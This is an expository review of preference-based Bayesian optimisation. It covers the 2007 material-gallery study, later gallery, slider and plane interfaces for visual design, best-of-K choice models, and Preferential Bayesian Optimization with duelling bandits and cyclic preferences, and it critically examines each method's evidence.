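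It isn't clear what baseline the simulations used. It chose the point of maximum variance, a common rule for learning a whole function, according to the text, but chose every point at random according to the caption of the error plot. If the caption is right, the simulations show only that EI is better than random choice. In *Sequential Preference-Based Optimization*, Dewancker, Bauer and McCourt (2018) compared EI with both a maximum-variance rule and random search, using a simulated user who could also declare a tie when two values were close. EI did better than both over ten runs on each of several test functions, so the 2007 result probably holds whichever baseline was used.

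The test functions are also easier than the artist's problem in one way, because each slider contributes separately. The best position for any slider is about 0.66 wherever the others are set, so someone who knew this could tune them one at a time. For the artist, fixing the darkness spoiled the shine. Brochu and colleagues admit that they chose the functions partly by intuition, because they found little guidance in the literature on perception about what a realistic function would look like.

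### The material gallery

For the second experiment, which had human participants, Brochu and colleagues built a gallery for choosing how a surface reflects light (its bidirectional reflectance distribution function). They used a standard reflectance formula with four adjustable parameters and drew each material as a sphere under natural lighting, because earlier research had found that people judge reflectance well under these conditions.

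For the study, they restricted the gallery to 38 materials from a database of measurements of real surfaces. At the start of a trial, the computer picked one of the 38 at random as the target and displayed it. The subject then saw two images at a time and clicked on the one that looked more like the target, until the target itself turned up. One image in each pair was always the incumbent, and one of three methods selected the other:

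- EI.
- Maximum variance, which selects the image whose utility is most uncertain.
- Latin hypercube sampling, a randomised scheme that spreads points evenly over the range of each parameter and ignores the user's answers.

Five subjects completed 50 trials with each method, 150 in all. The computer chose the method at random for each trial, and neither the subject nor the experimenter knew which one was running.

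| Method | Trials | Clicks to find the target (mean ± standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| EI | 50 | 8.56 ± 5.23 |
| Maximum variance | 50 | 17.87 ± 8.60 |
| Latin hypercube sampling | 50 | 18.40 ± 7.87 |

EI needed fewer than half as many clicks as either alternative. If the trials were independent, the gap of 9.3 clicks between EI and maximum variance would be about 6.5 standard errors, so chance is unlikely to explain it. The half-click gap between the other two methods is about a third of a standard error, so it isn't evidence that they differ. The *Tutorial* reports the same figures but calls the third method uniform random sampling, a discrepancy that hardly affects the result.

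A program with no model could show the 38 images in random order, keeping the subject's favourite on the screen and replacing the other image after every click. The target would appear on about the 18th or 19th click on average, or the 16th if the first four comparisons used eight different images. Maximum variance and Latin hypercube sampling were therefore no better than random search. EI was much better, which means that the subjects' answers helped the model find the target.

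### How far the study supports the claim

The study had only five subjects, and its 150 trials are not independent, because trials by the same person share that person's eyesight and patience. The computer assigned the methods at random, so differences between subjects should roughly cancel out when the methods are compared, and an effect this large would probably hold in a bigger group. But Brochu and colleagues give no results for individual subjects, so readers cannot check whether EI helped all five.

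The target image is a more interesting limitation. It lets anyone check whether the subject has found the right material, so the experimenters don't have to trust the subject's word that a surface is good enough. But "which of these looks more like the target?" is a question about similarity, and its answer stays fixed throughout the trial. A real artist may be unsure what they want, or change their mind after seeing something unexpected. Brochu and colleagues acknowledge that the task would be unrealistic as a test of the interface, and say they wanted to test only the model.

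The study also limited subjects to 38 materials, whereas the paper emphasises that the space of possible settings is infinite. None of the subjects used sliders, so the results don't show whether the gallery is faster than the manual adjustment it was meant to replace.

Maximum variance is a weak baseline for testing whether optimising beats learning the whole function. In a Gaussian process fitted to numerical measurements, the variance depends on where the measurements were made but not on their values, so a program following this rule could choose all its questions before receiving any answers, as the *Tutorial* notes. With comparisons, the answers affect the variance only indirectly, through the curvature of the posterior. Brochu and colleagues also suspect that the rule kept choosing materials from the corners of the parameter space, which reveal little about the rest. The experiment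 was therefore partly a test of whether it helps to use the answers when choosing the next question.

The information-based criterion of Houlsby and colleagues would have been a fairer baseline. It would probably have done better than maximum variance, although it would still use questions to distinguish bad materials from very bad ones. The 2007 study doesn't show how much of EI's lead would remain against this criterion.

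Bemporad and Piga (2019) give further evidence that a rough model is good enough for finding a maximum. In *Active preference learning based on radial basis functions*, they replaced the Gaussian process with a simpler function that only has to agree with the user's answers. On a test problem with two variables and 25 sampled points, their search moved toward the true optimum even though the fitted function had quite a different shape from the real one. They add that such a function may be useless for predicting a choice between two options far from those already tried.

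The argument for optimising seems right for the artist, and the study supports it, though the evidence is limited by having only five people and a weak method for comparison. The study supports the aim of finding the maximum more than it supports EI as the way to find it. Wu and Gardner (2026) share this aim in *Knowledge Gradient for Preference Learning* and report that their rule often outperforms existing acquisition functions.

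Learning all of f makes sense when nobody knows in advance how the model will be used, which is the case Houlsby and colleagues had in mind. If the artist's favourite surface turned out to be too slow to render, the artist would need to know which of the remaining surfaces came closest, and a model built only to find the favourite might predict this poorly.

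## Galleries and sliders for visual design, 2010–2026

In the 2007 material gallery, each click provided at most one bit of information. Researchers who later built design tools mostly kept the same model but let the user choose from four images, every position of a slider or a whole plane of settings. These choices can provide more information than a choice between two images, but they also take more effort to make.

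### Four animations at a time

Brochu, Brochu and de Freitas (2010), in *A Bayesian Interactive Optimization Approach to Procedural Animation Design*, had a smoke generator with 12 parameters that even its developers found hard to set. When they tried the 2007 method, their hand-picked kernel parameters worked badly, and the search kept showing settings from regions that never produce good smoke. Users could not fix a parameter's value once they understood it. They also found comparing pairs inefficient and wanted a larger gallery.

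The new gallery shows four animations and lets users restrict or fix any parameter. The four points with the highest expected improvement (EI) would give nearly identical animations, so the program chooses points one at a time. It finds the point with the highest EI, updates the variances as if the user had already judged it, and maximises EI again. It can do this before the user answers because the model's variance depends only on which points the user has judged. The update removes most of the variance around the first point, so the next point lies elsewhere.

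The program stores the user's preferences as ranked pairs, each with its own probit factor. It also drops the Laplace approximation and treats the peak of the posterior as the exact utilities, which Brochu and colleagues found simpler, more stable and about as good. This shortcut also usefully moves the peak of EI away from the incumbent. In the earlier one-slider example, EI peaked at position 0.28, right beside the incumbent at 0.3. With the shortcut, the variance near 0.3 almost vanishes and EI peaks at about position 0.02. The drawback is that the program treats the utility of every animation it has shown as known exactly, even after one noisy answer.

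### Settings learned from earlier sessions

One session contains too few answers to estimate the kernel, so Brochu and colleagues pooled sessions. For each kernel parameter, the program keeps a collection of candidate values. After a session, it shifts each candidate by a small random amount, weights the candidate by how probable it makes the utilities fitted in that session, and draws a new collection in proportion to the weights. The next session uses the average of the new collection. The procedure is partly circular, because the fitted utilities depend on the kernel then in use. Still, on a standard test function with four parameters, the search improved markedly over 25 simulated sessions.

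The program can also learn from earlier sessions which settings tend to produce good smoke. It replaces the zero prior mean with a sum of smooth bumps centred on clusters of settings from those sessions. The reasoning is that animators want a limited number of kinds of smoke.

A user study tested the gallery with five target animations made by an expert. Users saw one target and searched until they found an animation they considered close enough. The table gives averages for the tests with four free parameters. Error is the distance between the chosen settings and the target's.

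| Question | Sessions | Rounds | Animations viewed | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs, kernel set by an expert | 20 | 12.43 | 22.66 | 0.44 |
| Pairs, learned kernel | 20 | 8.45 | 14.44 | 0.36 |
| Four animations, learned kernel | 30 | 7.57 | 24.85 | 0.22 |
| Score for one animation | 20 | 28.35 | 28.35 | 0.31 |

The learned kernel saved four rounds, a difference of more than three standard errors if the sessions were independent. Going from two animations to four saved less than one round, which could easily be chance, and users had to view ten more animations. The error fell, but by only about 1.7 standard errors.

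The early arguments for choices over scores lacked the kind of test shown in the last row. Scoring took about twice as many animations as choosing between pairs with the learned kernel. Brochu and colleagues conclude that scoring is also less accurate, but their figures support this only for the comparison with the gallery of four. Users who scored animations ended slightly closer to the target than users who compared pairs.

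With all 12 parameters free, novices who set them by hand became so frustrated that the researchers stopped after three sessions. Users of the full gallery needed 5.38 rounds and ended with an error of 1.23. An expert working by hand reached an error of 0.91 after about 28 attempts.

In a final test, users looked for an animation they had only imagined. They needed an average of 6.50 rounds with the learned prior mean, compared with 11.25 without it, and rated the result slightly closer to what they had in mind. However, all 15 sessions with the learned mean came after the 15 without it, so practice may explain part of the gain.

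### What one pick tells the model

A user who picks the best of K options implicitly makes K − 1 comparisons, one against each rejected option. These comparisons share the winner's noise, so they are not independent, and the likelihood should not give each its own factor the way it would for ranked pairs.

Suppose options A, B and C have equal utility. A beats B with probability 1/2. If A has beaten B, its perceived utility at that moment was probably higher than usual, so its chance of also beating C is 2/3. The probability that A beats both is therefore 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3, as symmetry requires. Treating the two comparisons as independent would give 1/4.

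With normal noise, the correct probability is an integral without a simple formula. With Gumbel noise it becomes

P(i chosen) = exp(fᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(fⱼ),

which extends the Bradley–Terry model to K options. The derivation in *Personalized Image Generation via Human-in-the-loop Bayesian Optimization* shows where the shared noise enters. It fixes the winner's noise, multiplies the probabilities that each rival falls short of that level, and only then averages over the winner's noise.

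The next table assumes K equally good options. The bits are upper limits, since a noisy answer tells the model less.

| K | Probability of a given pick | If comparisons were independent | Bits per pick | Bits per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 1/3 | 1/4 | 1.58 | 0.53 |
| 4 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 2.00 | 0.50 |
| 6 | 1/6 | 1/32 | 2.58 | 0.43 |
| 10 | 1/10 | 1/512 | 3.32 | 0.33 |

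Picking one of four options can therefore give at most as much information as two pairwise choices. Treating the pick as three independent comparisons makes the model overconfident. If the four utilities have independent N(0, 1) priors, the winner's fitted lead is 0.77 with the correct formula and 1.04 with three separate Bradley–Terry factors. When the utilities are nearly equal, the separate factors also imply four times as much precision about that lead.

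Picking one image from four has the same upper limit on information per image viewed as picking one from two. This fits the animation study, where the larger gallery gave users more to look at without clearly reducing the number of rounds.

### Searching along a line

*Sequential Line Search for Efficient Visual Design Optimization by Crowds* (Koyama, Sato and colleagues, 2017) replaced the gallery with a single slider. Moving it changes all the design parameters at once, along a straight line through the design space, and the user stops where the image looks best. The first line joins two random points, and later lines run from the incumbent to the point with the highest EI. The program can extend a line by a quarter, partly because people may be reluctant to choose the very end of a slider. It never makes a line shorter than 0.25 when each parameter runs from 0 to 1.

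The model treats the chosen point as preferred to both ends of the slider, using the best-of-K formula with three options and every utility divided by a scale s. With s = 0.01, a point whose utility is 0.03 higher than that of either end has a 91% probability of being chosen. This is a convenient approximation rather than a true probability for the slider's position, because the chosen point becomes an option only after the user chooses it. Koyama and colleagues tried including more points from the line but saw no significant improvement. The formula also assumes independent noise for each option, which is implausible for neighbouring positions that look almost the same.

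The method is designed for paid crowd workers rather than one artist. The program sends each line to several workers and takes the median of at least five answers. Every worker does the task twice, the second time with the slider reversed, and the program discards a worker's answers if the two differ by more than a quarter of the slider's length. When workers disagree, s grows. If their positions have a standard deviation of 0.2, the same lead of 0.03 gives a probability of only 43%. The function f then represents the workers' shared taste, so the method suits someone who wants a photograph most people like, but not someone with unusual taste.

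A typical run used 15 lines and cost $5.25. Koyama and colleagues tested six photographs with six colour parameters, asking 33 people per photograph to choose among the original, the crowd's version and automatic corrections by Photoshop and Lightroom. The crowd's version received 23 to 32 of the 33 votes. They present this only as evidence that the method finds a popular choice, which seems right because the judges were other crowd workers.

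The slider also needed fewer rounds than galleries of two or four in simulations with 2, 6 and 20 parameters. Early in a search, EI tends to propose points at the edge of the design space. A gallery then shows mostly extreme settings, while a slider also covers the settings in between. The simulations favoured the slider in this respect, because the best point was at the exact centre. But the slider also did better when crowd workers tried to match a reference photograph, so its advantage does not depend only on that test function. Koyama and colleagues considered the slider task slightly harder than comparing images, but still comparable. In projective queries, a later approach to problems with many parameters, the user also picks the best point along a line.

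### Searching in a plane

*Sequential Gallery for Interactive Visual Design Optimization* (Koyama, Sato and Goto, 2020) extended the search from a line to a plane. The incumbent is the centre of a diamond and the point with the highest EI is one corner, which fixes one diagonal. The program chooses the other, perpendicular diagonal to maximise the average EI over 25 points spread across the diamond.

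The user sees the plane as a five-by-five grid of images and clicks the best one. The grid then zooms in on that image, covering a quarter of the previous area. After four clicks, the program takes the last choice as the best point in the plane. The method assumes that the coarse grid leads to the right region, so it could miss a small area of good settings between two images. The program records the final pick as a win over the plane's centre and four corners, using the best-of-K formula with six options.

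In simulations with 5 to 20 parameters, the plane search was significantly better than the line search after every round. Planes in random directions through the incumbent did about as well as carefully chosen ones for the first 1, 6, 4 and 10 rounds on the four test problems. In one example with 12 colour parameters, a user was satisfied after four planes, so a short session might gain little from choosing planes carefully.

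Those four planes required 16 clicks, each on a grid of 25 images, so a user might see up to 400 small images. Counting rounds therefore exaggerates the saving in effort, although glancing over a grid is much easier than judging 400 images one by one. Koyama and colleagues also had novices edit photographs in a small study, and the results suggest that beginners can use the interface effectively.

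*BO as Assistant* (Koyama and Goto, 2022) removed the extra questions. Its program gets the information it needs from the designer's movements of ordinary sliders and offers suggestions in the background.

### Banner advertisements with a minimum click rate

*Constrained Preferential Bayesian Optimization and Its Application in Banner Ad Design* (Iwai, Kumagae and colleagues, 2025) introduces a tool for designing banner ads that must both please the designer and reach a minimum click-through rate, the share of viewers who click. In a preliminary study, 12 professional designers each ranked three sets of three real banners by expected click-through rate. Only 3 of the 36 rankings were correct, while random guessing would get about 6 right. This gives no reason to rely on designers' predictions, though three sets of banners are too few to show that designers do worse than chance.

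The tool returns to pairs. It models the designer's utility f from the choices and uses a second Gaussian process for the click rate, which a machine-learning model predicts for every image shown. It then picks the pair with the highest value of

P(both images meet the minimum) × E[max{f(x), f(y)}].

The second factor is the expected utility of the better image, an acquisition function from 2022. Multiplying it by a probability is questionable, because the zero of utility is arbitrary. Suppose one pair has an expected best utility of 1 and a 50% chance of meeting the minimum, while another has 0.6 and 90%. The products are 0.50 and 0.54, so the second pair ranks higher. Subtracting 0.5 from every utility does not change any choice probability, but the products become 0.25 and 0.09, so the first pair now ranks higher. Expected improvement does not have this problem, because it measures a difference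 in utility.

The rule nevertheless worked well in simulations of 50 rounds. In a recolouring task with six parameters, about 90% of the images it showed met the minimum, and it approached the target faster than the alternatives. Without first training the click-rate model on 1,000 random colourings, the method did no better than the baselines. In a further test, training on only 50 colourings worked about as well.

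Iwai and colleagues then asked 11 professional designers to recolour two banners, one with 6 parameters and one with 12, making 50 choices for each. The tool applied the constraint to only one of the banners. Each choice took 4.2 seconds on average, or about three and a half minutes per banner. Seven to nine of the 11 designers responded favourably to each of four questions about the tool's handling of click rates and the stress of using it. One complained that the unconstrained version often showed "ridiculously bad ones".

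The instructions favoured the new tool, because designers needed to consider only their own taste with the constraint but also had to think about clicks without it. The researchers also told them that the click-rate model was reliable, and did not publish the finished banners to measure real clicks. The study therefore shows that designers liked having the tool handle this requirement, but not that the advertisements were better. Some designers also wanted to compare more than two images at a time.

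### Picking several images

*Personalized Image Generation* uses larger galleries to help a user who has a particular picture in mind but can't get an image generator any closer to it with words. The system, MultiBO, shows four images per round and lets the user select one or more. It searches over ways to stretch, rotate and bend the generator's internal features, which takes far fewer parameters than searching over pixels. It fills the gallery by taking points between the incumbent and the point with the highest EI, then shifting them at random, mostly in directions where the estimated utility changes quickly.

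When the user can select any non-empty set A of the K images, *Personalized Image Generation* uses

P(A) = exp(Σ_{i in A} fᵢ) / (Πⱼ (1 + exp(fⱼ)) − 1),

where the product runs over all K images. This treats each image as accepted or rejected independently, with acceptance probability exp(fᵢ) / (1 + exp(fᵢ)), and rules out the case where the user accepts nothing. The paper states that the formula reduces to the best-of-K formula when the user selects one image, but it does not. With four images of utility zero, there are 15 possible selections, so a particular single image has probability 1/15 rather than 1/4. The two formulas agree only if the user must select exactly one.

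Under this formula, adding a constant to every utility makes larger selections more likely, so the number of images selected is evidence of the gallery's overall quality. This is useful if users select everything they like. But if a user selects only the best image out of habit, the other three count as rejections, which lowers the estimated utility of the whole gallery.

In the experiments, a person chose a target image and guided the system towards it for 50 rounds. Thirty volunteers then judged which methods' final images were closest to the targets. MultiBO had a win rate of 71%, compared with 32% when an automatic similarity score replaced the person and 16% for DEMON, an earlier method that also used human choices. These two comparisons are the most informative because most of the other methods were not guided towards the target.

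The paper also varied the size of the gallery. The measure is LPIPS, a perceptual distance from the target, for which lower is better.

| Images per round | Distance from target |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.68 |
| 4 | 0.55 |
| 6 | 0.54 |
| 10 | 0.64 |

The paper attributes the poor result for ten images to less reliable choices. Four images did much better than two, and later simulations with another acquisition function also showed gains from four options. But every version had 50 rounds, so users with four images per round saw twice as many images as users with two. The result therefore shows that larger galleries can reduce the number of rounds needed, but it doesn't establish that they reduce users' effort.

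Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on which takes longer, choosing or producing the images. Fifty choices between pairs and 25 picks from four can each yield at most 50 bits in total. At the banner designers' pace of 4.2 seconds per pair, the picks from four would save time only if each took less than 8.4 seconds. When the program needs minutes to produce each image, the number of images matters more, and the animation study's results favour pairs.

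## Modelling the comparison itself: Preferential Bayesian Optimization, 2017

The design tools that followed the 2007 method estimate a utility for each option and derive the user's choices from it. In *Preferential Bayesian Optimization*, González, Dai and colleagues (2017) instead used a Gaussian process to model comparisons between pairs of options, and derived each option's quality from these as its average chance of winning. They thought Brochu's expected-improvement method chose its comparisons too greedily, and borrowed ideas from the field of duelling bandits to explore more widely.

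### A classifier for pairs

González and colleagues minimise a cost g(x), which is the latent utility with its sign reversed, so lower values are better. For a pair [x, x′], let

h([x, x′]) = g(x′) − g(x),

which is positive when x is the better option. The user prefers x with probability

π([x, x′]) = 1 / (1 + exp(−h([x, x′]))).

This is the Bradley–Terry likelihood again, but with a different prior. Chu and Ghahramani put a Gaussian process on the utility of single options, while González and colleagues put one directly on h, which takes the concatenated settings of both options as input. Learning h is then ordinary binary classification, and the fitted classifier gives a win probability for every possible pair.

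### From win probabilities to a best option

The classifier doesn't directly give a value for a single option, so the method needs a rule for turning wins into a ranking. The Copeland score of x is the share of all options x′ for which π([x, x′]) is at least 0.5. González and colleagues use a softer version, which averages the win probabilities themselves:

C(x) = average of π([x, x′]) over all x′.

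When the options fill a continuous space, the average is an integral over the space divided by its volume.

Suppose three options have g = 0, 1 and 3. The average includes each option's probability of 0.5 against itself.

| Option | g | Against A | Against B | Against C | Copeland | Soft-Copeland |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.73 |
| B | 1 | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.67 | 0.55 |
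| C | 3 | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.22 |

If choice probabilities depend only on differences in g, the option with the lowest value of g always has the highest soft-Copeland score. When g(a) < g(b), the difference g(x′) − g(a) is larger than g(x′) − g(b) for any rival x′, so a is more likely than b to beat that rival. Its average probability of winning, which is its soft-Copeland score, is therefore also higher. The argument works for any curve along which the probability of winning increases with the difference, including the probit.

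It also shows that the average isn't strictly necessary. Against C alone, the three options win with probabilities 0.95, 0.88 and 0.50, which already puts them in the right order. *Lipschitz Dueling Bandits over Continuous Action Spaces* (Sharma, Jain and colleagues, 2026) uses this idea and compares options against one fixed reference in each round. Good options all beat a weak reference nearly every time, so it takes many answers to tell them apart.

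González and colleagues use "Condorcet winner" for the option with the highest soft-Copeland score, which is its average probability of winning. Most of the literature, including *Copeland Dueling Bandits* (Zoghi, Karnin and colleagues, 2015), uses the term for an option that beats every other option with probability above 0.5. The option with the highest average win probability is normally called the Borda winner. Busa-Fekete, Hüllermeier and El Mesaoudi-Paul describe the Borda ranking as a "soft" version of Copeland's in *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits* (2018).

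The two winners are the same option whenever a utility function explains the choices, but they can differ otherwise. Suppose A beats both B and C with probability 0.6, and B beats C with probability 0.95. A is the Condorcet winner in the usual sense, but its soft-Copeland score is 0.57 and B's is 0.62, because B beats C so often.

### Three rules for the next comparison

González and colleagues propose three acquisition functions, each of which scores a whole pair.

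**Pure exploration** selects the pair whose win probability is most uncertain. Selecting the pair whose outcome is hardest to predict would waste questions, because an outcome can be unpredictable even when the win probability is well known. Suppose the user has compared two nearly identical surfaces many times, and the model puts the win probability at almost exactly 0.5. The next answer is a coin flip and would add nothing to the model. For another pair, the win probability is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.9. That answer is just as hard to predict, but it would be strong evidence of which surface is better. The variance of the outcome is 0.25 in both cases, while the variance of the win probability is about zero for the first pair and 0.16 for the second. Houlsby and colleagues made the same distinction using entropy.

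**Copeland expected improvement** (CEI) adapts expected improvement to the soft-Copeland score. Let c* be the highest score of any option at present. For each candidate pair, the program imagines that x wins, refits the model and finds the new highest score, c*ₓ. It then does the same for a win by x′. The acquisition function is

CEI = π([x, x′]) · max(0, c*ₓ − c*) + π([x′, x]) · max(0, c*ₓ′ − c*).

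If x has a 60% chance of winning, and the highest score would rise from 0.70 to 0.74 after a win but fall to 0.69 after a loss, CEI is 0.6 × 0.04 = 0.024. The loss adds nothing because CEI counts a fall in the highest score as zero.

Because CEI ignores falls in the score, it can be positive even when the answer cannot change the recommendation. Suppose that the same option stays on top whatever the answer, and that its score is equally likely to rise or fall by 0.05. CEI is then 0.025. The rule therefore rewards comparisons that might only confirm the current favourite, which may be one reason it stayed too close to known good options in the tests.

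CEI is also slow. With one slider and 33 positions there are 1,089 ordered pairs, so checking them all takes 2,178 refits for a single question. With two sliders it takes about 2.4 million.

**Duelling Thompson sampling** is the rule that González and colleagues recommend. Thompson sampling, an idea from 1933, draws one function at random from the posterior and acts as if it were the truth. An option that has a 30% chance of being the best therefore gets its turn about 30% of the time. The duelling version has two steps:

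1. Draw a random h from the posterior, compute every option's soft-Copeland score under it, and take the highest-scoring option as x.
2. Hold x fixed, and choose as x′ the option for which the probability of x beating x′ is most uncertain.

Early in a search the random draws differ greatly, so x varies widely. As answers accumulate, the draws become more alike and x settles near the best option. In the second step, the logistic curve makes the method less likely to choose a rival that x is almost certain to beat. If h has a standard deviation of 1, the win probability has a standard deviation of about 0.21 when the mean of h is 0, but only about 0.03 when the mean is 4.

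### Duelling bandits and the experiments

A bandit problem is named after the slot machine, or one-armed bandit. A player repeatedly chooses among several machines, or arms, with unknown average payouts, and tries to lose as little as possible while finding out which pays best. In a duelling bandit problem, the player picks two arms at a time and learns only which of them won. This problem arises when a search engine mixes the results of two ranking methods on one page and records which results the user clicks.

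The usual measure of success is cumulative regret, which adds up how far both arms fall short of the best arm in every round. Busa-Fekete and colleagues point out that a round adds no regret only when the player compares the best arm with itself. Cumulative regret makes sense for a search engine, where every bad page annoys someone, but the artist mostly cares about the final surface, which simple regret measures.

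Ailon, Karnin and Joachims (2014), in *Reducing Dueling Bandits to Cardinal Bandits*, proposed Sparring, in which two ordinary bandit algorithms each choose one side of the comparison and are rewarded when their choice wins. It performed best in their experiments, although they could only conjecture a bound on its regret. González and colleagues used Sparring to represent the bandit approach, treating each point on a grid as a separate arm.

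"Preferential Bayesian Optimization" tested the methods on four standard functions: Forrester, which has one input, and six-hump camel, Goldstein and Levy, which have two. A simulated user answered according to the logistic rule. Each run began with 5 random comparisons and had a budget of 200, and most methods had 20 runs. After every answer, the researchers recorded the true value of g at the option each method would recommend.

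Duelling Thompson sampling consistently did best. Pure exploration did reasonably well but had more trouble covering the space when the function had two inputs. CEI was so slow that González and colleagues ran it only five times, all on the Forrester function. Brochu's method did poorly on all four functions, which they attributed to its greedy choices and a badly calibrated model. Random comparisons led to a mediocre recommendation.

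Sparring could learn almost nothing about the two-input functions within 200 comparisons, because it has to try every arm and the grid had about a thousand. González and colleagues therefore ran it for 4,000 rounds on the six-hump camel function, compared with 200 for duelling Thompson sampling. By the end of those 4,000 rounds, Sparring had almost converged.

This comparison mainly shows the value of assuming that similar settings have similar quality. Sparring doesn't assume this, so it can't use a win at one grid point to judge the neighbouring point. Brochu's method, which uses a Gaussian process on single options, does make the assumption, but it differs from duelling Thompson sampling in both its model and its acquisition function. González and colleagues tried several acquisition functions on their pair model but never ran the same one on both models. The results therefore support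 the combination of model and acquisition function, but don't show that modelling pairs helped.

*Multi-dueling Bandits with Dependent Arms* (2017) introduces a method that models single options with a Gaussian process, draws two random functions from it and compares their best points. On the Forrester function, this method had much lower regret over 100 comparisons than a 2016 workshop version of González and colleagues' method. The test isn't decisive, because it used a bandit measure of regret and gave the workshop method a lengthscale of 1 on an input that runs only from 0 to 1, while the new method had a lengthscale of 0.2. The workshop method was also too slow to include in the test with two inputs.

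### The price of modelling pairs

González and colleagues list the doubled input of the Gaussian process as a limitation, because a space with twice as many dimensions needs far more data to cover. The soft-Copeland score also adds computation, because the program has to average over all rivals for every option it considers. On a grid with 33 positions per slider, the average is a simple sum, but with six sliders the grid would have 1.3 billion points, so the program must use a random sample of rivals instead.

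Finding the option with the highest score requires a separate search. For one experiment, *Projective Preferential Bayesian Optimization* (2020) fitted a classifier to 2,000 random comparisons and then ran 500 steps of ordinary Bayesian optimisation to locate the top-scoring point. *Top-k Ranking Bayesian Optimization* (2020) returns to a Gaussian process on single options partly for this reason, since the best option is then the peak of the posterior mean.

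A more basic problem is that a standard classifier has no built-in rule that swapping its two inputs reverses the preference. For example, a user might prefer a setting of 0.3 to 0.8 on a single slider. With a plain squared-exponential kernel on pairs and a lengthscale of 0.2, the correlation between h([0.3, 0.8]) and h([0.8, 0.3]) is exp(−6.25), or about 0.002. If the program swaps the two images on the screen, the model's prediction is therefore close to 50:50, as if the user had never answered. The preference kernel of Houlsby and colleagues gives the correct correlation, which is exactly −1.

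A common fix is to enter every comparison twice, once in each order, and average the two predictions. This doubles the data and still doesn't guarantee transitive preferences, so the model can predict that a user prefers x to y and y to z, but not x to z. Benavoli and Azzimonti tested this with a simulated user who chose between combinations of temperature and humidity. After training on 130 comparisons, a Gaussian process with the preference kernel predicted 95% of new choices correctly, compared with 86% for a standard Gaussian process classifier with the doubled data and 85% for a small neural network. When two known answers implied a third, the preference kernel always predicted it correctly, while the other models did so 94% of the time. The simulated user had a utility function, so the test favours the model that assumes one.

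### When choices go round in circles

The freedom that makes a pair model perform worse in that test could help when a user has no single utility function. The artist might compare two shiny surfaces by colour but compare a shiny surface with a matt one by realism. Switching criteria this way can make the artist's preferences cyclic. González and colleagues did not design the 2017 method to handle this, since they assumed that h is a difference in cost.

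In *Learning Inconsistent Preferences with Gaussian Processes*, Siu Lun Chau, Javier González and Dino Sejdinovic dropped that assumption. Their model requires only that swapping the options reverses the sign of h, and it gets this from the kernel

Cov(h([u, u′]), h([v, v′])) = k(u, v)k(u′, v′) − k(u, v′)k(u′, v),

where k is an ordinary kernel on single options. Exchanging u and u′ changes the sign of the whole expression. Nothing in it makes h a difference between two utilities, and Chau and colleagues prove that, with a suitable k, the model can approximate essentially any continuous pattern of preferences that reverses when the options swap places.

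This generality makes each answer less informative. Suppose x, y and z are unrelated options, and the user picks x over y. Under the utility model, with independent N(0, 1) utilities and √2σ = 1, x is probably good, so the probability that the user will pick x over z rises from 50% to 61%. Under the general model, it stays at 50%.

In simulations in the same paper, Chau and colleagues gave 30 items hidden types and used a different utility function for each pair of types. The general model predicted held-out choices much better than the utility model when there were several types, but the utility model was better when there was only one type and few comparisons.

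They then tested the models on real contests. The table gives the percentage of held-out results that each model predicted correctly, averaged over 20 random splits.

| Data | Items | Comparisons | Gaussian process, utility | Gaussian process, general | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chameleon fights | 35 | 104 | 51 | 78 | 71 |
| Lizard fights | 77 | 100 | 80 | 83 | 77 |
| American football | 32 | 213 a year | 51 | 59 | 65 |
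| Citations between papers | 1,025 | 1,000 | 66 | 74 | 62 |

Chau and colleagues take these results as support for their conjecture that such inconsistencies are everywhere in real preference data, but the evidence is weaker than it looks because the logistic regression is also a utility model. It was trained on every comparison in both orders, which forces a linear model to give the two items opposite weights. Its prediction is then a difference between two weighted sums, so it cannot represent a cycle. Yet it beat the general model on football, and it scored 71% on the chameleons, where the Gaussian process with a utility scored 51%, no better than chance, so cycles can't fully explain the Gaussian process's poor result.

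The general model beat both utility models on the chameleon and citation data, which suggests that a single utility doesn't fully describe those comparisons. But none of the four data sets records people choosing what they like.

Zoghi and colleagues looked for cycles more directly, using 136 methods of ranking search results. They estimated every pairwise win probability from simulated clicks, drew random subsets of the methods and measured what share of the subsets had a Condorcet winner in the usual sense. That share fell rapidly as the subsets grew. The simulated users in this test kept reading after finding a relevant page, but under two other standard click models, the full set of 136 had a Condorcet winner.

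Benavoli and Azzimonti argue against assuming cyclic preferences by default. They think it is more accurate to model why a user seems irrational, such as noise, differences too small to notice or conflicting aims, than to assume that the user is irrational. This seems right for short sessions, in which real cycles are very hard to detect. Someone who compares three equally good options in pairs and chooses at random produces a cycle 25% of the time, the maximum under the Bradley–Terry model. A user who really prefers A to B with probability 0.9, B to C with 0.6 and C to A with 0.6 would produce one 34% of the time. Reliably distinguishing these two rates would take roughly 150 repetitions of all three questions.

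### What "best" can still mean

For that last user, no option beats both of the others, so there is no Condorcet winner in the usual sense. The Copeland score ties all three, because each beats exactly one rival. The soft-Copeland score picks A, with 0.60 to C's 0.50 and B's 0.40. *Best-of-Both-Worlds Multi-Dueling Bandits* (2026) notes that a winner by this average always exists, and cites earlier work that found it more robust to estimation errors than the Condorcet winner.

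But the average depends on which rivals are in the set. Suppose A, B and C are kinds of surface rather than single surfaces, and 80% of the slider space produces surfaces like C, with 10% each for A and B. The scores become 0.46 for A, 0.54 for B and 0.50 for C, so B wins. A programmer could cause this by rescaling a slider, without any change in the user's preferences. When a utility function exists, the winner does not depend on the mix of rivals, because the best option beats each rival more often than any other option does. In Zoghi and colleagues' search-ranking experiment, the Copeland and Borda winners overlapped in only 51% of cases.

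Another answer is the von Neumann winner, a lottery over the options with probabilities set so that it does as well as possible against its strongest rival. Here it picks C two-thirds of the time and A and B one-sixth of the time each, and it wins exactly half its comparisons against any single option. *Back to Blackwell* (2026) builds on this idea to train language models on the cyclic judgments of other language models. A lottery can work for a system that produces many outputs, but it is of little use to an artist who needs one surface.

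Chau and colleagues suggest replacing the single ranking with clusters of comparable items. A utility function explains choices within a cluster, while choices between clusters are random. With L clusters, the matrix of h values for all pairs has rank 2L. Their method estimates this matrix, extracts its 2L strongest patterns and groups the items that share them. In simulations with two or three clusters, it usually recovered the groups better than the alternatives, but a simpler method did equally well when nearly every pair had been compared.

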